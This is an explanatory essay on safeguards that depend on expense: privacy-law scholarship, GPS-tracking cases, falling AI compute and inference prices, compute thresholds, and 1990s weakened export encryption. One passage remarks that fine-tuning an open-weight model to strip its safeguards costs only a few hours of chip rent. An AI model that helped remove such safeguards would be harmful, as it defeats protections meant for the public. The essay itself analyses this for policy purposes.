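# Safeguards that depend on cost as AI computing gets cheaper

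## Safeguards that work by making things expensive

A cost-based safeguard limits harm because getting past it is expensive, whether or not doing so is also illegal. Long encryption keys work this way, and so did paper archives before people scanned them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the price of building the most capable systems has kept most people from building them, and some laws and safety measures depend on that price being high. Since computing gets cheaper every year, these safeguards tend to weaken even when nobody repeals them.

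A courthouse archive shows how cost differs from other protections. A judge can seal a file, which prohibits people from opening it, but someone willing to risk the penalty still can. A clerk can shred the file, which makes recovering its contents technically impossible at any price. Or the clerk can leave the file in a basement among thousands of others, open to anyone who asks. Reading it is then legal and possible, but finding it might take a week, and hardly anyone has a reason to spend that long. This protection ends when someone puts the files online and makes them quick to find.

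### Cost as a protection in privacy law

Legal scholars worked on this idea well before it came up in AI policy. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argued that statutes and court rulings protect only part of what people regard as private. Much of the rest, he argued, is protected by physical and technological barriers that make intrusion difficult or expensive, which he called structural constraints. Some are explicit, such as a landowner's fence or a programmer's encryption of a message. Others are latent, meaning that nobody designed them and they follow from the state of technology. His main example of a latent constraint was paper court records. Finding one person's bank details meant a trip to the records office, repeated requests to a clerk and a search through thousands of pages.

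On Surden's account, law is a kind of cost too. A would-be offender weighs the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection and conviction. But the penalty comes after the act, if at all, whereas a structural cost comes before it. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but can't exceed 100 miles per hour in a car whose computer prevents it. Structure is therefore the stronger protection while it lasts, but any invention that lowers the cost also removes the protection, without a vote in the legislature. The loss of privacy when court records go online is as real as if lawmakers had repealed a privacy statute, but much easier to miss.

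Surden concluded that the absence of a law is poor evidence that society chose to leave an interest unprotected, because policymakers rarely ask which mechanism is preventing a harm as long as something prevents it. He wanted them to look for interests protected only by cost, and to do so before the cheap technology spread. He also saw an advantage in replacing a lost cost with a law. The labor of searching paper files deterred historians as well as identity thieves, but a statute can treat the two differently.

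The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Investigators had attached a GPS tracker to Antoine Jones's Jeep and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, but for different reasons. The majority relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three colleagues, considered the trespass minor. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". GPS made it easy and cheap to watch a car constantly for four weeks. Previously, this would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

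The old cost had limited surveillance without ruling it out, so Alito declined to decide whether long tracking would also be a search in cases of extraordinary crimes, where the police might have paid for it anyway. He thought legislation was the best remedy, but Congress and most states had passed none, so he held only that four weeks was too long, without setting a limit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that limited police resources and community hostility normally keep surveillance in check, and that a cheap, secret method avoids both.

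Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) did in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. (The title comes from Alito's joke that a similar stakeout in 1791 would have required a gigantic coach or a very tiny constable.) They estimated that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour, based on pay and benefits of about $131,000 a year and 2,600 working hours. Secretly following a car takes five agents in five cars. Using a radio "beeper", the technology of the 1980s, takes two agents in one car behind the target. A GPS device takes four agent-hours to install and remove, plus a service fee of about $40 a month.

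| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car with a beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier (T-Mobile) | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from the carrier (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over 28 days, the five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device ("nearly 775" in the essay). The estimates leave out equipment and the time agents spend reviewing the data, but neither omission looks large enough to matter. If the police bought a $1,000 tracker and used it once, the cars would still cost about 150 times as much.

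From these numbers Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb, that if a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Fourth Amendment should apply. The rule fits the case law. Beepers cut the cost of a covert tail by a factor of only about 2.6, and in 1983 the Court allowed the police to use one to follow a car on public roads. GPS tracking for four weeks is cheaper than beeper tracking for the same period by a factor of 295. For a single day, the factor is only 11, just over the rule's threshold of 10.

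They concede that ten is somewhat arbitrary, but the choice of baseline seems a bigger difficulty. Three successive techniques, each five times cheaper than the last, would cut the cost 125-fold, yet a court that compared each technique only with the one before it would never object. They answer the possible objection that the rule punishes the police for being efficient by saying that ordinary gains in efficiency are welcome, and that the rule is for radical gains in power that arrive without any new legal check.

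The courts have since moved in the direction Alito indicated, without adopting a price test. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a warrant that made Google hand over data on phones within 150 meters of a robbed credit union. The Supreme Court held that acquiring such data is a search, even for a short period, partly because the police could reconstruct people's past movements "with no real effort". Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, reported that the vote was 6-3 and that the ruling does not ban police access to the records. Fourteen years after *Jones*, a legal check has partly replaced the expense that used to limit this kind of tracking.

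Another response is to add delay or effort back deliberately. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects cases in which engineers have done this. An iPhone locks its user out for longer after each wrong passcode. The stock exchange IEX sends all trading messages through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds and reduces the advantage of high-speed traders. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues for preserving some inefficiency in automated policing, partly to guard against perfect enforcement of every law. People chose these inefficiencies and can increase them later, which no one could do with the effort of searching records in a courthouse basement.

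### Some terms from AI

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During *training*, the developer's computers adjust these weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. Training the most advanced models takes specialized chips and many millions of dollars.

A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers and regulators count the computing that went into a model in FLOP and write the totals as powers of ten (10²⁶ FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this count to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second.

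*Inference* means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. Each answer takes far less computing than training did, but a popular service produces so many that their total can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude.

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a comparatively small amount of data, usually to make it better at some task or change its behavior. It needs much less computing than the original training, so anyone who has a model's weights can alter it fairly cheaply.

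An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and fine-tune. The developer has already paid for the training, so people who download the model don't have to. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes the resulting spread of capabilities as irreversible.

### Barriers and triggers

A rule or safety measure can depend on cost in two ways. One is as a *barrier*, where the cost itself stops people. This kind of barrier protected the anonymity of ordinary internet users. A skilled investigator could often work out who was behind a pseudonym, but the hours of labor were worthwhile only for important targets. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems could do this work for $1 to $4 per profile. The test accounts were probably easier to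 identify than most, so the success rates may not carry over to careful users. The fall in price is the more important finding. The systems used clues that a human investigator would recognize, and the barrier failed because using those clues had become cheap.

In AI, the main barrier is the cost of training. A group that cannot afford to train a model with a dangerous ability, and cannot get one from someone else, does not have that ability.

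A *trigger* is a measured cost or quantity of computing that determines who must follow a rule, without preventing anyone from going ahead. For example, some towns require a building permit when the price of a repair exceeds a set sum; the homeowner can still do the work, but an inspector will look at it. In AI, a compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model or its developer, such as a requirement to test the model and report the results. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using the threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, since the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger.

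Falling costs weaken barriers and triggers in different ways. A barrier fails when the harmful act becomes affordable. A trigger can stay in force, with every developer obeying it, while the models its drafters worried about fall below its FLOP threshold. Better algorithms cause this by reducing the FLOP needed for a given ability. Cheaper chips don't change the FLOP count for any particular model, but they let more developers afford to reach the threshold, including the small companies and universities that the high price had kept outside the rule.

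### How long a barrier lasts

Heim and Pilz use "critical period" to mean the time between when a rich developer discovers a new ability and when groups with less money reproduce it. The length of this period matters because governments can use it to prepare defenses. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of that length.

Suppose that getting past a barrier costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor g each year, so that g = 2 means it halves annually. After t years the cost is C divided by g multiplied by itself t times, or C/gᵗ. An attacker who can spend B gets through when that figure has fallen to B. Solving for t gives

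t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a barrier costs $50,000 to overcome and an attacker has $500. The cost has to fall a hundredfold before the attacker can afford it, which takes ln(100)/ln(g) years. That is about 11.5 years at g = 1.49, 2.9 years at g = 5, and exactly 2 years at g = 10. All three rates come from measurements of AI costs, which the next section examines, and they differ mainly because people measure different things.

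How long the barrier lasts depends much more on how fast the cost falls than on how high it starts. Raising the starting cost tenfold, to $500,000, adds 5.8 years at the slow rate but only one year at the fastest. Surden wrote that latent constraints lose their force gradually and also that they fail suddenly. Both fit the formula, because the cost declines smoothly but a person with $500 can't afford it until the year it drops below $500.

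Heim and Pilz report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For an experimenter with $5, the barrier lasted about four years, which implies that g was at least 3.8.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but real costs sometimes drop in one step. Extrapolating from the change in cost between cars and beepers would not have predicted the 295-fold drop that came with GPS. The formula also assumes a fixed budget. If the attacker's budget grows by a factor b each year, the denominator becomes ln(g × b), and in the example above a budget that doubles annually shortens 11.5 years to 4.2. Attackers also differ in wealth, so a barrier stops deterring governments and large companies long before it stops deterring a hobbyist.

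Finally, the formula accounts only for money. An attacker may also lack skill, data or staff, or may fear prosecution, so the barrier can last longer than estimated. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers deployed around the time of *Jones*. Bankston and Soltani calculated that following that many targets with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the whole bureau employed. A bigger budget could not have supplied enough agents quickly, but the trackers removed the need for them.

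## How fast the price of AI computing is falling, and by which measure

The yearly rates used above (1.49, 5 and 10) measure two different prices. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much computing each year as the year before, while the rates of 5 and 10 are for the price of running a model that reaches a fixed score on a test. Two other common prices are the hourly rent of a chip and the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability. People call any of the four "the price of compute", but they don't always move in the same direction. At the end of November 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that chip rents had risen over the year while the price of using AI models had plunged.

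### The rent of a chip

A company without its own data center can rent AI chips from a cloud provider by the hour. Most published rental prices are for Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud providers each month and checks their answers against transactions. According to the firm's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

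Those figures are midpoints of fairly wide ranges. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the middle half of one-year prices at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023, $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. Measured by the midpoints, rents fell by a factor of about 1.26 a year for two and a half years, then rose over the next six months to their spring 2024 level.

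Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal partly to demand, especially from AI agents that write software and work through long tasks. Supply was also lower than planned. Memory prices were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, server makers raised prices by more than their added costs, and some cloud operators postponed or dropped new installations. AI labs also renewed their old H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market.

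SemiAnalysis' composite index barely reflected this. It combines the contract survey with prices collected from cloud providers, gives the largest clouds the most weight, and stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. The index probably stayed flat because on-demand providers set fixed prices and rarely change them, so when demand grows, they run out of chips before they raise prices. On-demand H100s were sold out from February. For a newcomer without a contract, the shortage was probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

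Figures for the autumn come from other indexes and are not one-year contract prices. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on September 7, up 22% from $2.69 a month before. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips were falling back on old ones. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised rate, from 36 listings, was $3.53. The advertised rate was 29% higher for the same chip at about the same time, a gap nearly as large as the whole rise that SemiAnalysis recorded over the winter.

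By late November there were signs of a chip surplus. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) reported that SpaceX was cutting its rents and Anthropic was handing back chips, and that new curbs on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips might free up more capacity in the US. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus. The 2026 rise may be ending, though it's too early to tell.

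These price swings matter much more to investors than to safeguards. At the one-year contract price, running eight H100s for ten hours cost $136 in October 2025 and $188 in March 2026. The extra $52 would stop almost nobody who could afford $136.

### Computing per dollar of chips

Price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, has a clearer trend. The research group Epoch AI measures it as the average amount of computing bought per dollar spent on AI chips each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that it has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years.

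Price-performance grew unevenly, hardly changing until the middle of 2024 and then about doubling once buyers were spending most of their money on Blackwell chips. Someone who had measured only the first part of the period would have concluded that progress had stopped. A forecast for a particular year can easily be wrong by one chip generation, even if the long-run rate is right.

The figure also covers only spending on chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center to its servers. Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. If memory stays expensive, the next generation of chips may bring a smaller gain in computing per dollar.

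The rent for an existing chip can rise even while new chips deliver more computing per dollar. An H100 does the same number of operations per second as it did in 2023, so when its rent rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, renters paid 38% more for the same computing. Buyers of new chips get the improvement directly, but renters get it only when the owners of those chips have to compete for customers.

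### Training a model to a fixed level of ability

Researchers disagree far more about how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving than about how fast chips are. Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing a given level of ability takes, and estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold.

The low estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results on how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted ordinary text, then fitted an equation relating prediction error to a model's size, the amount of its training data and its year of publication. The effect of the year shows how much less computing a later model needs for the same error. They estimated that the computing needed halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year. The 95% confidence interval was 5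 to 14 months, or yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8.

The high estimates come from comparing finished models on tests of ability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, averages ten widely used tests into a single index. For each score on the index, a line fitted through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model shows how fast the compute needed for that score falls. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the median rate is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is 57-fold.

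The gap between the median of 16 and the weighted average of 57 is a reason to distrust the average. Slopes at individual scores range from a factor of 2 a year to almost 30,000. The steepest, for a score of 45, is based on only six models released within seven months, starting with Grok 3. xAI probably used more computing than it needed to train Grok 3. OpenAI's o1 may have reached that score earlier and with less computing, but there is no good estimate of its training compute. Without that score, the weighted average falls to about 25 and the median hardly changes.

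Even 16 is more than five times the low estimate, mainly because the two methods measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied only the initial training on large amounts of text. The index also reflects what developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning a model or training it to reason at length before it answers. Some of that saving is real, but reasoning moves part of the computation from training to inference, which a count of training FLOP leaves out. Developers of newer models also know which tests people will use, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model may get the same score as an older one with somewhat less ability.

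Distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes it faster to match an existing capability than to develop a new one. A developer who can distill from a stronger model may see something like the high rate, while one who can't should expect a rate closer to the low one.

The size of the training run matters too, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues showed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate, based on work by Ho and colleagues, that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the period's main innovations on small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from the literature that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

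Most of the gain the researchers then found came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, from modest in small training runs to enormous in large ones. After allowing for this, the researchers could explain a gain of a factor of 6,930. For small models, however, the total gain was less than a factor of 100 over eleven years, or at most about 1.5 a year. A university group training small models has therefore seen much slower progress than the usual factor of 3 a year suggests.

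### Running a model at a fixed level of performance

Running a finished model is called inference, and users usually pay for it by the token, a short piece of text. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the cost of inference falls when the quality of the work stays the same. They took the lowest token prices listed for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 from old copies of the Artificial Analysis website, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a test.

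For their main results they kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. To these they fitted the equation

ln(price) = a + b × ln(s/(1 − s)) + c × t

where s is the share of questions a model got right and t is time in years. The middle term holds performance constant, in a form that allows for the fact that no score can exceed 100%. For the same score, the price falls by a factor of e⁻ᶜ each year, where e is about 2.718 and c is negative if prices are falling.

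| Test | Yearly fall in price (factor) | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The paper rounds these results to a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The estimate for software is very weak, and its interval includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose.

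Part of the fall comes from competition, since a company can cut its profit margin without any technical improvement. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any cloud provider can offer these, so none can charge much more than its costs. Their prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science test and 4.7 on the mathematics test. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware leaves a factor of about 3 a year from better algorithms, and Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49 gives nearly the same result. On the mathematics test, the factor for all models was 11.7, which is 2.5 times the factor for open-weight models, so competition may explain a good deal of the overall fall.

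Epoch AI had earlier found much faster declines. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) reported that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their numbers are lower. They priced whole tests, whereas Epoch AI priced tokens, and newer models often use many more tokens per question. Their data began a year later, after what may have been an unusually rapid early phase. They also had almost ten times as many models per test.

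The cost of the whole test is the better measure for judging a safeguard, because a person who wants a task done has to pay for every token. But the factor of 5 to 10 a year is an average over models of very different ability. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top band of scores on the science test, and by only 1.7 in the lowest. Prices seem to fall fastest for abilities that have only recently become possible, and safeguards are most likely to concern those abilities.

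These data end in November 2025. Phillips attributes the further fall in 2026 to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could raise prices again, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### The rising cost of the most capable models

The best models are getting more expensive to train, even as any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the computing they use grows by a factor of 5. Each dollar of training therefore buys about 1.43 times as much computing as the year before (5 divided by 3.5). That is close to the 1.49 measured from chip purchases, which makes both figures more believable.

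Company accounts show a similar rise. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both figures include the cost of running models for customers as well as training them.

Gundlach and colleagues found that completing a test with the record-holding model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as tokens became cheaper. To explain how this can happen, they give a hypothetical case in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the record costs ten times more than before. When they held the cost of taking the science test constant, about half of the measured progress on it disappeared.

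### The same capability over three years

Suppose a developer spends $100 million and 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with some dangerous ability. If chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year and algorithms by a factor of A, the cost of training an equally capable model three years later is

$100 million / (1.49 × A)³

| Improvement each year | FLOP needed after three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
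| Chips only | 10²⁶ | $30 million |
| Chips, and algorithms by a factor of 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.1 million |
| Chips, and algorithms by a factor of 16 | 2.4 × 10²² | $7,400 |
| Chips, and algorithms by a factor of 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | $140 |

The last row isn't believable, and the one above it is doubtful. Both extend a catch-up trend beyond the two and a half years, at most, over which it has been measured. They also shrink the training run to a size at which the transformer loses much of its advantage. Applied for one year, the factor of 16 gives a cost of $4.2 million, which seems possible for a developer who can distill from a stronger model. For three years, $1.1 million is a cautious estimate, and the figure could well be much lower.

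Higher rents would only delay this. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, they offset a 38% rise in rents in about three and a half months. If the leading developers' costs keep growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, their largest training run will cost $4.3 billion by the end of the three years, almost 4,000 times the price of reproducing the old model. Frontier AI can therefore look more exclusive every year even as many more people become able to afford models that were recently at the frontier.

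### Which price matters for which safeguard

When a safeguard relies on the expense of training a dangerous model from scratch, the relevant price is the fixed-capability cost in the last column of the table. Better chips and algorithms both reduce this cost, but over three years algorithms reduce it far more, even at the lowest estimate. The cost of frontier training determines how many companies can be first to reach a capability, and so how many a government has to watch at that point. After the capability first appears, the frontier cost is a poor measure of how expensive it is to train a model that has it.

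The FLOP column is the relevant one for a compute threshold. A rule that applied from 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the model in the example, but three years later an equally capable model would need only about one twenty-seventh of that amount, even at the slow rate. A dollar threshold also depends on chip prices, so a rise in chip rental prices can put a developer above the threshold even if its model is no more capable.

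The computing cost of fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards is the hourly rent of a chip multiplied by the hours of use. Because the work takes few hours, a new method that halves them, or a free set of instructions, would matter more than any change in chip rents in 2026.

When the danger comes from doing something many times, the relevant measure is the price of inference at a fixed level of performance. For example, AI systems have identified pseudonymous internet users for $1 to $4 per profile. If that cost falls by a factor of 5 each year, the same work will cost 20 to 80 cents per profile after one year and 4 to 16 cents after two.

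## Encryption weakened for export, 1992 to 2015

The cost of breaking encryption is easier to work out than the cost of training an AI model. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of bits, can read it. Anyone else can try every possible key, and the key's length determines how many there are. In the 1990s, the US government let American companies sell encryption of any strength at home, but generally limited keys to 40 bits in their mass-market software for foreign customers. Officials wanted this encryption to be affordable for the government to break but too expensive for most others.

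### What the rules allowed, and why

The US arms regulations of April 1992 listed cryptographic systems, including software that could keep information secret, as "Auxiliary Military Equipment" (quoted in Valenta, Cohney and colleagues, *Factoring as a Service*). Exporters needed a license. That same year, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed with the software industry on a faster licensing route for products with weak encryption.

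*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) described the export policy as of late 1995. Mass-market software could use the ciphers RC2 or RC4 with 40-bit keys. The government considered anything else case by case. It had approved the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), its own cipher for sensitive but unclassified data, for some uses such as financial transactions.

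These ciphers are symmetric, meaning the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message. Two computers that have never been in contact need a safe way to agree on that key, and early web browsers mostly used RSA for this. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product (recover the two primes) can work out the private key. The export limit was 512 bits for RSA keys, compared with 40 for symmetric keys. RSA keys have to be at least ten times as long as symmetric keys for the same security, because factoring doesn't require trying every possibility.

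Software companies had to apply for individual approval to export products with keys longer than the limit. The government wanted keys within the limit to be short enough that it could afford to break them, but long enough that other eavesdroppers could not.

The controls were meant to preserve wiretaps and foreign intelligence. The NSA and the FBI expected to lose access to much of what they could lawfully intercept if popular products had strong encryption on by default. No law restricted encryption inside the US, so export control was their main way to limit it. A hostile government could write its own software, but most people, including most criminals, use whatever encryption comes with a product. Weak defaults in American software would therefore keep much traffic readable, even if the most serious adversaries avoided them.

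The government considered 40 bits too few to protect valuable secrets. It chose 80 bits for its own Escrowed Encryption Standard, under which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys, so they would not need to search for them.

### The arithmetic of key search

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or 1,099,511,627,776. On average a searcher finds the right one after trying half of them, about 550 billion. With n chips that each test r keys per second, the average time to find a key of k bits is

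T = 2ᵏ⁻¹ / (n × r)

In late 1995 a programmable chip that cost $200, or about $400 mounted on a card for an ordinary PC, could test 30 million keys per second. At that rate, testing 550 billion keys would take about 18,300 seconds, or five hours. A card that ran continuously for three years would find more than 5,000 keys, at about eight cents each. Spending $10,000 on 25 mounted chips would make it possible to find a key every 12 minutes. The price would still be eight cents per key, because the work can be divided among chips without any loss.

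Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Finding a 56-bit key therefore takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work as finding a 40-bit key, so the same card would need 38 years and each key would cost about $5,000 to find. Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so the export limit saved users almost no money.

When the price of computing halves, an attacker can try twice as many keys for the same money, which cancels the protection of exactly one bit of key length. If the price halves every D years, a key of k bits will cost as much to break in t years as a key of k − t/D bits costs today. Blaze and colleagues assumed, following Moore's law, that computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, so D was 1.5. At that rate, a 56-bit key would take 24 years to become as cheap to break as a 40-bit key is today, and a 128-bit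 key would take 132 years.

The same rule also gives a rough estimate of the 40-bit limit's strength when it began. Three years before the panel's estimate, computing cost four times as much, so a $400 card would have needed about 20 hours and roughly 30 cents per key. The limit was probably never strong enough to stop anyone who seriously wanted to break the encryption.

### The 1996 panel

The key-length report came from seven cryptographers and computer scientists who met for a day in Chicago in November 1995. They included Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, who co-invented RSA and created RC4. The meeting was supported by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members had a commercial interest in exporting products with stronger encryption. But the report gives the price and speed of each chip, so anyone can check its calculations.

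| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Almost none | Spare time on existing computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Casual hacker | $400 | Programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 18 months | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 |
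| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | Programmable chips | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

An attack like the one in the first row had already happened. Two graduate students at the École Polytechnique in Paris had recently found a 40-bit key from Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, in a few days, using idle time on the school's computers at no cost to themselves or the school.

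The panel recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection in 1995. An agency with $300 million of custom chips would take about 70 days to find a 75-bit key, at a cost of $19 million, and could find only five a year. Few messages are worth that much to anyone. But a cipher may stay in use for decades, and some secrets, such as medical records, have to last a lifetime. So the panel added 20 years of Moore's law, which is 20/1.5 or 13.3 bits, rounded up to 14, and advised a minimum of 90 bits for new systems. (Password systems can build in a similar allowance for cheaper computing, which "Costs designed to rise as computers improve" covers.)

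By the same arithmetic, DES was as strong in 1975, when its designers proposed it, as a 70-bit cipher was in 1995. Even when DES was new, critics estimated that a machine able to find one DES key per day would cost about $20 million.

The table also suggests why the government's aim was hard to achieve with a fixed key length. An agency with $300 million can buy 30 times as many custom chips as a company with $10 million, so it can break keys almost five bits longer in the same time. If the agency can only just break a key today, the company will be able to break it in about seven years under Moore's law. The agency's advantage over a hobbyist with a $400 card is about 100 million to one, because the agency has a far larger budget and custom chips do far more work per dollar. That advantage equals nearly 27 bits, or 40 years of Moore's law.

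In 1995, a 56-bit limit on keys could have kept hobbyists out for decades while letting the NSA read the traffic. Breaking a key of that length would have taken the agency 12 seconds and a hobbyist 38 years. No limit could have kept out large companies and foreign intelligence services for long, and the 40-bit limit kept out none of the attackers in the table.

### The public breaks of 1997 and 1998

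In January 1997, RSA Data Security offered prizes for finding keys of various lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found the 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 idle workstations. The decrypted message said that this was why people should use a longer key. In June, volunteers pooling thousands of computers over the internet found a 56-bit DES key after about four months.

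Officials drew a different conclusion from the DES result. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that thousands of computers working for months to read a single message would be no help in a kidnapping. He had a point, since police need an answer quickly and usually have more than one message to read. But searching for keys on general-purpose computers is expensive, and the panel had already estimated that custom chips would be far faster.

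The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tested that estimate by building a machine for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken four and a half days. EFF published the full design as a printed book, because the export rules restricted electronic copies of encryption software but not printed ones. In January 1999 the machine and a network of about 100,000 volunteers' computers found another DES key in just over 22 hours.

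The panel overestimated what an attacker could build. Its estimate, scaled to a budget of $250,000, was that custom chips would break the cipher in four hours on average. EFF's machine was about 27 times slower, even though EFF built it more than two years later. Part of the reason is probably that EFF's money also had to pay for the design work. The error equals nearly five bits of key length, or about seven years of Moore's law. It didn't change the panel's advice, because a cipher that can be broken in four days is also unsuitable for banking.

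The DES machine also made the official position awkward. Limiting exports to 56-bit keys did little to preserve the FBI's wiretaps if the FBI couldn't break those keys. If it could, so could other people with a quarter of a million dollars, and the government was encouraging banks to depend on a weak cipher. The NSA, with its much larger budget, may have been able to read DES traffic all along, but it didn't say so.

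### The end of the limits, and what they achieved

The government raised the limit in steps. From the start of 1997, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery (a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key) within two years. In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the White House announced that it would drop this condition. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began allowing companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

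Cheap key search was only one reason for the change. American companies were losing sales to foreign companies that sold strong encryption, and online shopping depended on customers' trust. In 1999 a federal appeals panel also ruled that the limits on publishing encryption source code violated the First Amendment.

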